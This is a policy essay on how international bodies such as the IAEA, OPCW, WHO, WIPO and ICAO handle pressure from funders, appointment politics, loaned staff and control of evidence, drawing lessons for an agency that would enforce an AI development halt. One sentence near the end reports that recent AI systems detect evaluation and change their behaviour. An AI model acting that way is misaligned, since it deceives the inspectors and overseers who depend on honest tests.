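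The United States has faced little penalty for leaving the WHO. The WHO's Constitution has no exit clause, but in 1948 the United States reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it paid its dues for the current year. It did not pay them, so the WHO still treats it as a member. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reported that in May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote a year later if about US$280 million remained unpaid. Losing its vote is a small penalty for a government that says it has already left. The WHO was also lenient with the seven Soviet-bloc states that walked out in 1949 and 1950, later letting them return for a fraction of what they owed.

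A large payer may still have influence after it leaves, because it can bargain over its return. In AFP's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and one of seven candidates to succeed Tedros at the WHO, called the American exit "not a total disaster" but promised to start talking to Washington right away if elected.

A halt body would be more vulnerable than the WHO to losing a major member. The WHO can still fight epidemics without the United States, though less effectively, whereas a halt would probably collapse if a leading AI state left and resumed development. Financial reserves would let the body keep paying its inspectors if that state threatened to withhold funding, but they would not prevent the halt from collapsing if it left.

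### Fees instead of dues

An organization can escape much of this pressure if it earns its own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs systems that let companies and inventors apply for patents and trademarks in many countries at once. Fees from these systems provide more than 90 per cent of its income. The Office of Management and Budget planned for only about US$1.4 million in American dues to WIPO in 2025. The 15 per cent penalty that cost ICAO US$2.4 million would cost WIPO about US$0.2 million, less than a thousandth of its yearly income. A government could instead threaten to leave WIPO's patent system, but if it left, its own companies would lose a service they use.

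This security also weakens each member's control over the staff. Heldt and colleagues count WIPO as a case of agency slack, and an episode from 2012 shows why members might worry. WIPO had sent computers to North Korea and Iran as technical assistance without first asking the Security Council committees that oversaw sanctions on the two countries. American politicians were furious, but US dues were so small that withholding them could not do much. Members can still discipline the staff by voting together, but a dissatisfied government has lost a means of discipline that it could use alone.

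Fees also make an organization dependent on its customers. WIPO earns more when companies file more applications, which is fairly harmless because its job is to help them file. It would be riskier for a halt body to charge companies for permission to run large data centres below the agreed limit, because it would gain income from every doubtful case it approved. States could remove this incentive by fixing a total levy in advance and dividing it among all large chip makers and data centre owners, whatever the inspectors decided. Under either arrangement, the body would still lose its income when the halt ended.

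## Who chooses the head and the staff

Governments choose the head of an organization even when it earns its own income. The head directs the staff, shapes what reaches the governing body and usually picks the senior officials, so a government with power over the head's career may not need power over anyone else.

Governments can influence the head from selection onward, by backing a candidate whose views they already know or by asking for promises from one who needs their votes. Later they can refuse the head a second term or try to remove him or her early. A head who wants a second term has reason to avoid annoying the states that will vote on it, particularly in the year or two before the vote. That reason disappears in a final term, unless the head hopes for a better job that some of the same states will decide.

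How much influence this gives any one government depends on the voting rule. The IAEA's Board appoints a Director General by a two-thirds majority, so if all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes and any 12 members can block the appointment. A Board member that wants to prevent the head's reappointment therefore needs eleven allies.

At the World Trade Organization, a single state can block appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, because members fill its seats by consensus. Heldt and colleagues recount that several American administrations did this because they thought the judges had overstepped their authority. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear an appeal. Refusing to reappoint someone is a normal way to punish slack, but here one government used it to close a court that served more than 160 members.

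### José Bustani's removal

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The OPCW inspects chemical plants and verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and it later accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. That would have sent OPCW inspectors to Iraq while the United States was building its case for war.

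The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal hears employment disputes from many international organizations. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, describes what happened next. The United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted for the motion, 5 against, and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 of 41, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against it.

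The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, in which every member has a vote. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Its two-thirds rule counts only votes for and against, so this time the abstentions did not help him. The 48 votes were 87 per cent of those cast but came from slightly less than half of the states that took part, so they would have fallen well short under the Council's rule.

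The OPCW told the Administrative Tribunal that the dismissal was a political decision, which no employment court could review, and that a Director-General was not a staff member. The judges rejected both arguments and held that heads of organizations have fixed terms partly to protect them from pressure, a protection that would mean nothing if members could end a term whenever they liked. Members could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after the head had answered the charges before an independent and impartial body. The Conference had given no reason beyond a "lack of confidence" in Bustani.

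The ruling awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The judges did not decide whether the American complaints about his management were true. They also did not rule on his claim that the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to an American threat to withhold money, although they wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at Washington's insistence.

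In principal-agent terms, the OPCW's members had taken back authority they had granted. The ruling limited their power to do so, which moved the Director-General somewhat closer to Majone's trustee. But it offered little practical protection. Bustani did not ask for his job back, and a successor had already been in office for about a year. The OPCW paid the damages from a budget funded by all its members, so most of the cost fell on states other than the one that had demanded his removal. The ruling probably helps later heads most, because they can cite it if a government tries the same thing.

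### ElBaradei and Amano at the IAEA

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had led the IAEA since 1997, kept his post despite American opposition. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. When he sought a third term, the United States objected, citing a convention among large donors that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him.

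The United States found neither a strong rival candidate nor enough allies to block ElBaradei. It dropped its objection after he met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later. There is no public evidence that he promised anything in return.

ElBaradei stayed and Bustani went, even though the voting rules made ElBaradei easier to oust. The United States needed two-thirds of the votes cast to remove Bustani, whereas a little over a third of the Board could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment. Timing and reputation probably mattered more than the rules. By 2005 the search for Iraqi weapons had failed, which made ElBaradei look right, and Britain, France and Germany were relying on his inspectors during their negotiations with Iran. He was also far better known than Bustani, so dropping him would have done governments more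 political damage.

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded him. In July 2009 the Board elected Amano by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention, and 23 was exactly the number he needed. In a cable to Washington that October about a conversation with Amano, American diplomats in Vienna wrote that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. They added that he expected to make some concessions to developing countries, which wanted him to be independent. The Guardian published the cable in 2010 from the WikiLeaks collection.

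The cable is good evidence that Washington regarded Amano as a friend. It is weaker evidence of what he intended, because diplomats like to report success and Amano, who had won with exactly the votes he needed, had reason to reassure his supporters. It also doesn't show that the United States had to press him. If his views were already close to Washington's, selecting him would have been enough, and no later observer would find a threat or an improper instruction.

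His record in office is mixed. In November 2011 the Agency published a detailed account of suspected Iranian weapons research, which critics thought relied too much on Western intelligence. But after Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the Agency kept reporting that Iran was complying, until Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in July 2019. A different report would have suited the American government much better. Personnel decisions are harder to check, since outsiders rarely learn whom a head considered and turned down.

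### Rafael Grossi's candidacy

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has led the IAEA since December 2019. In November 2025 Argentina nominated him to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a candidate needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain.

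Those five governments also sit on the IAEA's Board, where each has one of 35 votes. Grossi could offend any one of them and still win another term in Vienna, but any one of them could alone end his candidacy for Secretary-General. ABC Color's *Grossi se muestra aún "optimista" de poder ser elegido secretario general* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters, during an IAEA Board meeting that November, that as a candidate he was in the hands of the Security Council's members.

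The UN's rules to limit such conflicts of interest are mild. Candidates must disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Candidates who hold UN posts should suspend their work in those posts, or at least consider doing so, according to [Re]Group's *The Ultimate Cheatsheet* (2026). Grossi was still leading the IAEA in November 2026, three and a half months after the Council's first straw poll.

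His support fell during the voting. In the poll of 5 November, nine members encouraged his candidacy and four discouraged it, placing him second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, according to The National's *Costa Rica's Grynspan extends lead in race* (2026). By the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven members voted for him and eight against, including three permanent members. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Council had still not recommended anyone, with Guterres due to leave at the end of the month. Some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker.

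The ballots do not show which permanent members opposed Grossi. Impacto Castex's *Rafael Grossi sigue segundo en la carrera por la ONU* speculates that they were China, Russia and perhaps Britain, because of Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* says that China thought him too close to Washington and that Russia disliked his involvement in the war in Ukraine.

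If these accounts are right, Grossi did not manage to please all five permanent members, and perhaps nobody in his position could have. The Agency reports on Iran and on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, and the five disagree about both. A head seeking their support might favour the state most likely to help, or might avoid saying anything definite. No public evidence ties his candidacy to a particular IAEA decision. But it gave governments that already disputed his reports on Iran another reason to question his motives, and he could not easily disprove their suspicions.

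States could stop a head from seeking reappointment by offering a single long term, as the European Union does for the president of the European Central Bank. They would also have to restrict the jobs a former head can take, or the head would aim for the next post instead, as happened here. With a single long term, however, they would lose the chance to drop a poor head after four or five years. For a halt body, states would also need to settle who takes over if they cannot agree on a successor, because a government that wanted a weaker inspectorate could otherwise keep the top post empty.

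### Staff on loan from governments

For staff below the head, it also matters who controls their next job. The chemical weapons treaty, like the founding treaties of the IAEA, the WHO and ICAO, forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. But an official on secondment who expects to return to a ministry at home may know what that ministry wants without being told.

The Soviet Union generally let its citizens work at the UN only on secondment, and it made them hand over part of their salaries. The United States also tried to control its nationals. In the early 1950s it set up a board to examine the loyalty of Americans who worked for international organizations. UNESCO's Director-General, himself an American, then declined to renew the fixed-term contracts of several American staff who had refused to cooperate with the board. The tribunal that later heard Bustani's case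 ruled in the staff's favour in 1955. Because these officials were not seconded, the episode shows that a fixed-term contract can expose even an organization's own staff to pressure from a government, if the head is willing to act for it.

Weapons inspections in Iraq allow a comparison of borrowed and directly employed staff. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports badly damaged UNSCOM, which never returned to Iraq. The Security Council replaced it with a commission (UNMOVIC) whose inspectors the UN employed and paid.

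In their few months in Iraq, the new inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and later searches supported these findings. Some American critics had expected them to be less capable than their predecessors. Their record suggests that an inspectorate can work well without seconded staff, but one short mission is not conclusive, particularly since its leaders still used intelligence from governments.

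The IAEA combines the two approaches. Its inspectors are its own employees, but governments also provide "cost-free experts" and pay their salaries. These experts mostly help with analysis, equipment and training. The United States has run such a support programme since 1977. The Agency's budget has barely grown in real terms, so it would struggle to pay for the same skills itself, but the arrangement lets donors decide which skills it gets. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, but one who goes home after three years still knows in detail how the Agency detects cheating, and that knowledge could help a government that planned to cheat.

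National quotas share out influence more openly. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Director General is to recruit first for competence and integrity, then consider members' contributions and a wide geographical spread. A mixed staff makes it harder for one country to dominate an office, and inspectors from rival states can watch each other. But quotas also encourage governments to think of certain posts as theirs.

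In practice, member states can be represented very unevenly on the staff. Nikolay Lozinskiy, an inspector at the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* (2019) that 106 of ICAO's 192 members had no nationals in the posts meant to be distributed geographically. Another 30 had more than their target.

### ICAO's Council and its staff

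ICAO's Council meets for much of the year, and its members have offices in the same building as the secretariat. Many of the people Lozinskiy interviewed, including Council members, said the Council sometimes behaved like a management team. The Secretary General needs approval from the Council or its President to fill a post at either of the two director grades. A Council committee first reviews the selection report to check that the shortlisted candidates meet the criteria and that the rejected candidates were treated fairly.

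Another committee, of four Council members, meets weekly to examine agreements with outsiders, including offers from governments to lend staff. The Council's President then decides whether to accept. The number of these seconded staff rose from 19 in 2010 to 95 in 2017, or from 2 to 9 per cent of ICAO's workforce. Over the same years, regular staff fell from 723 to 698, while the number of consultants and contractors grew from 144 to 246.

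The Joint Inspection Unit advised the Council in 2007 to let the Secretary General make appointments at every level. The Council refused, and Lozinskiy repeated the advice twelve years later. His main objection was that the arrangement blurs responsibility. If a director performs badly, the Secretary General can blame the Council for approving the appointment, and the Council can blame the Secretary General for proposing it.

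The Council's involvement may explain why Heldt and colleagues found no slack at ICAO, but that does not rule out capture. It is less dangerous for thirty-six governments to approve a director together than for one government to place its own candidate. But approval goes through small committees and the President, so a determined member has fewer people to persuade, and states outside the Council have no say. The risk from staff on loan depends more on which governments lend them, and for which posts, than on how many there are.

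### Secure staff or short contracts

Staff with secure careers can resist an individual government because it has little to offer or threaten them with. They can also resist the members as a group. In Heldt and colleagues' comparison, staffing rules that favour the secretariat are almost a necessary condition for slack.

Short contracts reduce that risk, as the FAO's reliance on temporary workers may have done, but they also reduce expertise. If an inspector needs two years to become fully useful, one who can stay for seven years, the usual limit for professional staff at the IAEA, gives the organization five fully useful years. If inspectors had to leave after three years, each would give it only one, and about two-thirds of them would be learning at any time. Lozinskiy similarly warned that ICAO could damage its institutional memory by relying on consultants, contractors and seconded staff,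 who made up a third of its workforce.

This problem would be acute for a halt body. Few people can tell from a data centre's records what its owner has been training, and most of them work in the countries and companies that the body would inspect. The body would have to recruit some of them, and many would expect to go back.

The length of the contracts would probably matter less than who decides what happens to the inspectors afterward. An inspector on a seven-year loan from a ministry depends on that ministry throughout, while one on a three-year contract that the organization can renew depends on the head instead, as the Americans at UNESCO discovered. A government with influence over the head could then influence the inspectors too, unless someone else reviewed renewal decisions.

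## Who controls the evidence

Even inspectors with secure jobs can report only what they can find out, and much of that comes from parties the agency cannot command. The state or company under inspection controls the buildings, the records and the people who know what happened. Governments with intelligence services may know of sites the inspectors have never heard of, and those governments choose what to tell them.

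Either can distort the overall picture without lying. Suppose two states each hide ten sites, and inspectors working alone would find two in each. If a third government dislikes only the first state and gives the inspectors the addresses of five more sites there, they will report seven violations in the first state and two in the second. Every finding would be accurate, but the first state would look three and a half times as bad.

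### Iraq's hidden programme

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned how little its inspections could detect. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. About twice a year, inspectors checked its declared nuclear material against Iraq's own accounts, but they did not search elsewhere. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing large electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited. American intelligence also missed most of the programme. According to a survey commissioned by the US Air Force, the bombing campaign began with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

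After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team using American intelligence caught up with a convoy carrying the enrichment machines away and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Other states would not accept searches like these, but they agreed to more than before. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites and could use information from governments. It soon needed both powers in North Korea. The Agency's own samples led it to suspect that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that might hold the waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and the Board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. Because the suspicion came from the Agency's samples, the case did not depend on American intelligence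 alone.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, which may contain traces of uranium years after equipment has been removed. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi wrote that without the protocol he could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities.

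States also kept some control over who inspects them. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can refuse an inspector the Agency proposes, or withdraw its consent later. This protects states against spies, but it also lets them remove the people who know their programmes best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country.

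Iran objected to two more inspectors in August 2025, after they had taken some pages of a design document from the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi called this an oversight that had not compromised the plant's security, and noted that the Agency had returned the pages within two weeks. The mistake was small, but it gave Iran a respectable reason to exclude the inspectors. A single refusal breaks no rule, though the Board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections.

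### The UN commission and American intelligence

UNSCOM, which searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, depended on governments for equipment and intelligence as well as loaned staff. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Israel and others supplied tips. It did its best work when it combined such help with its own evidence. In 1995, for example, it used foreign suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

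Iraqi security forces were also moving documents and equipment to hide them from the inspectors. In 1996 UNSCOM began listening to their radio traffic to learn how they did this, and it needed American equipment and analysts to do so. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had also hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM's video cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

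By then the inspections had ended. In December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and within about a day the United States and Britain began bombing targets that included Iraqi security organizations. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, largely to excuse its own obstruction, and the newspaper reports made that accusation credible.

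### Checking the intelligence in 2002 and 2003

When inspections resumed in November 2002, governments again supplied tips, but this time the inspectors tested the most important claims themselves and published the results. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. The United States claimed that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The IAEA examined the tubes and the purchase records, interviewed Iraqi engineers, and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, as Iraq had said.

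The documents about uranium from Niger took much less work to check. The United States handed them over in early February 2003, about two months after the Agency asked for its evidence. Agency staff compared them with public information and found obvious errors, including a letter dated 2000 that bore the name of a minister who left office in 1989.

The Agency was right about Iraq's nuclear programme but could not prevent the war, which began less than two weeks after ElBaradei reported these findings to the Security Council. Hans Blix, who led the UN's other inspectors, later said they had visited many sites suggested by intelligence services but found something at only three, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

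### Iran since June 2025

The case against Iran began partly with foreign intelligence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and Israel shared material from it with the IAEA. Inspectors followed up leads about undeclared sites, took samples and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2025 Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of an organized programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes this as clear evidence of past violations but finds no evidence of a current illicit programme.

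On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). In the resolution, which the IAEA released the same day, the Board also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons. Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act on that finding alone, so a state cannot clear itself by withholding information from inspectors. The Board found that Iran had hidden material and failed to explain it, but did not accuse Iran of a proven diversion. Najafi's objection that the Agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" (2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*) therefore does not address what the Board found.

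Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, Iran treats the timing in June 2025 as proof that the resolution's sponsors had a hidden agenda. The sequence was similar in 2026. On 27 February Grossi reported unexplained activity at bombed sites, and the United States and Israel attacked again the next day.

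The timing is weak evidence that the Agency's findings caused either attack. Israel had prepared its 2025 operation for months, and Donald Trump's sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just expired. But even without proof of a connection, Iran would be more reluctant to admit inspectors if it thinks their reports could help an enemy choose a target or justify a strike.

Attempts to restore inspections have mostly failed. In August 2025 Iran proposed that the Agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. The two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution demanding information. Before the first attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency's standard is to check such material every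 month, but by the end of November 2026 it had not done so for more than seventeen months. It also did not know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants was.

The Agency can buy satellite images from private companies, so it relies less on governments for them than it did in the 1990s. The images it used showed vehicles at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

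Najafi argues that war has made access impossible, that the IAEA itself stopped inspecting first, and that treaty law permits suspension in that case. The danger is real, since the fighting resumed in the summer of 2026, but it does not fully explain Iran's choices. The IAEA lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. Iran also admitted inspectors to the Bushehr power station in June 2026, although it had reported attacks on that site four times in March and April. Grossi said in September that Iran was refusing to cooperate until it reached a wider political agreement, which suggests that it was also withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations.

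In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States say the IAEA Board put off the required report to the Security Council at five meetings to give Iran more time. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto sanctions.

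Inspectors visited Bushehr again later that month but no other facility (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

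Eslami has also accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*. The public evidence for this is weak. In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents that it said showed Grossi working with Israel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes one as an Israeli request to meet him when he chaired a group of nuclear exporting countries. JNS is sympathetic to Israel, but a request like this is ordinary diplomacy and would prove little.

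Iran has a better argument about whom the Agency investigates. Israel helped to expose Iran's secret sites but has never joined the NPT, and no inspectors examine its nuclear weapons programme. The uranium particles are still good evidence against Iran, because the Agency's inspectors collected them.

### The origin of COVID-19

The WHO had much less to work with when the World Health Assembly asked it in May 2020 to identify the source of COVID-19. It had to negotiate access with the Chinese government. Chinese scientists carried out the first studies, and seventeen foreign experts reviewed them in Wuhan in early 2021 with seventeen Chinese colleagues. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received only a summary.

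The two groups wrote their report together and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, said later that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention a laboratory accident only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. The party under investigation had both supplied the evidence and helped write the findings. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories.

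The WHO then appointed a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety of the city's laboratories.

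Foreign intelligence did not supply the missing evidence. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, but it did not publish evidence that the experts could test. Some useful data came out almost by accident. China had held samples from the market for three years when, in early 2023, Chinese scientists posted genetic data from them on an international database. Researchers abroad downloaded the data before it disappeared and found raccoon dog DNA in samples that also contained the virus. This showed that susceptible animals had been at the market, but not that they were infected.

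A badly regulated animal trade and a laboratory accident would both embarrass China, so its secrecy does not show which explanation is right. The WHO has no equivalent of the IAEA rule that lets the Board act when inspectors cannot verify a state's account. China could therefore leave the question open with few formal consequences.

### ICAO's safety audits

ICAO has had more success getting states to open their records. After trying voluntary, confidential assessments, its members agreed to compulsory safety audits from January 1999. Auditors examine the national aviation authority, which licenses pilots and certifies airlines, rather than inspecting every airline.

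Before a visit, the authority answers a long list of standard questions about its laws, staff and procedures. The auditors then spend a week or two in the country, interviewing officials and comparing the answers with licences, inspection reports and other files. They may also visit an airline or airport to see whether the authority's inspectors do what their manuals require. The state can comment on the draft findings and must propose a plan to correct any faults. ICAO scores the state by the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

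The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means the authority has let an airline or other operator work without meeting minimum international standards. ICAO gives the state a short time to fix the problem, then informs the other members.

At first ICAO distributed only summaries of its audits to member states. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make results public within two years, and ICAO said it would name any state that withheld consent. Almost all states consented. ICAO now publishes scores and unresolved safety concerns, but not all the documents behind them.

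Thailand's response is some of the best evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. In early 2015, auditors found that its aviation authority had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines in March, ICAO publicly listed the safety concern in June, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new aviation authority and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO removed the listing in October 2017. But the first restrictions came before the public listing, so telling other regulators may have mattered more than telling passengers. Thailand also had a large tourist industry to protect.

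Average scores rose from roughly 60 per cent in the early 2010s to almost 70 per cent a decade later. Publication may have helped, but ICAO also trained officials, revised its questions, and re-audited some states more often than others. Research on another public rating gives some support to the idea that publication helps. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that governments were more likely to outlaw human trafficking after the United States began to rate their efforts publicly. But poor ratings could also lead to American sanctions, so that study does not isolate the effect of public embarrassment either.

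### Why some findings were stronger

| Case | Agency's own collection | Other sources | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared material only | Little use of intelligence | Limited |
| UNSCOM by 1998 | Extensive, but mixed with American spying | Several governments, with the United States dominant | Regular reports to the Security Council |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Extensive | Several governments, Iraqi records and public information | Results given in open meetings |
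| Iran to June 2025 | Samples and inspections | Israeli and other intelligence | Board decided to release the reports |
| Iran since June 2025 | Bushehr, few other visits and satellite images | Intelligence that inspectors cannot check on site | Board continues to release reports |
| COVID-19 origin | Almost none | Chinese studies, published research and some leaked or withdrawn data | Reports published, much raw data withheld |
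| ICAO audits | Visits and official files | State's own answers, sometimes other regulators | Scores published by default |

The agency's ability to collect its own evidence seems to have mattered most, because it let inspectors use intelligence without having to trust it. They could sample a site that Israel had named, or compare an American document with public records. Having several sources offers less protection if they share the same mistake, as many Western intelligence services did about Iraq in 2002.

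Publication helps outsiders check a finding and act on it, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. It can also reveal the inspectors' methods to cheats, and Iran fears that it helps attackers. Inspectors' access also depended on other pressures. Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of an American invasion, and most states accept ICAO's audits because they want other countries to admit their airlines.

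In an AI halt, the leading states would probably own most of the important data centres and have the best intelligence on the rest. Rivals such as the United States and China would have good reason to expose each other's violations, which would give inspectors competing sources from the start. They would have much less reason to expose an ally, or a violation that both of them wanted to continue. A small member without data centres or an intelligence service of its own would have to rely entirely on the inspectors.

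Those inspectors would need evidence independent of the companies' own reports, perhaps from the chip registries and data-centre audits that Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Testing the AI systems would not be enough, because recent systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Inspectors might therefore get misleading evidence of what a system could do, even from an honest company that gave them full access to it.

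## How industries capture technical agencies

A company that controls its own records can mislead inspectors, but it may also try to influence the agency's rules and staff. Economists have studied this influence mostly in national regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although it never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

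### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers €1 a year and gives five companies an extra €1.5 million each. The customers lose €10 million and the companies gain €7.5 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company can afford to spend a lot to keep the rule, while a customer who gave up an afternoon to oppose it would lose more than the €1 at stake. In Stigler's account, political systems therefore tend to ignore weak preferences, even when a majority holds them.

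Stigler thought industries wanted four things from governments: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. His first test used state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers had many trucks, and where railway journeys were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. They were also looser where roads were better, but a government concerned only about road damage would have chosen the same. His second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave weaker results, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

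The imbalance is probably larger in international organizations. A passenger who thinks an ICAO standard is too lax would have to persuade a government, which would have to persuade other governments. But an industry does less well when its opponents are also few and organized. Stigler found that vets, whose main customers were livestock farmers, got licensing laws later in states with more livestock. Under an AI halt, lax enforcement would put everyone at risk and benefit a few companies enormously, but those companies' rivals would probably be few and organized too.

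### The price of an honest report

Industries also know more than their regulators. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this with a company, an agency that regulates it and a legislature that pays both. The company knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds proof of which they are, but the legislature depends on what the agency reports.

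If the agency reports proof that costs are low, the legislature can pay the company less. If the agency reports nothing, the legislature has to offer terms that a high-cost company could accept, and a low-cost company keeps the difference as profit. The low-cost company would lose this profit if the agency reported its proof, so it has a reason to keep the agency quiet.

The company can pay an official to pretend that the search found nothing, but hidden payments are inefficient. Both sides risk punishment, and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than it cost. Laffont and Tirole assume that giving the official a benefit worth 1 costs the company 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost of making the payment. The official will report the proof if:

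reward for reporting ≥ stake / (1 + λ)

If the company's stake is 100 and λ is 1, the company spends 2 for every 1 the official receives. It can therefore offer the official at most 50, so a reward of 50 is enough to keep the official honest.

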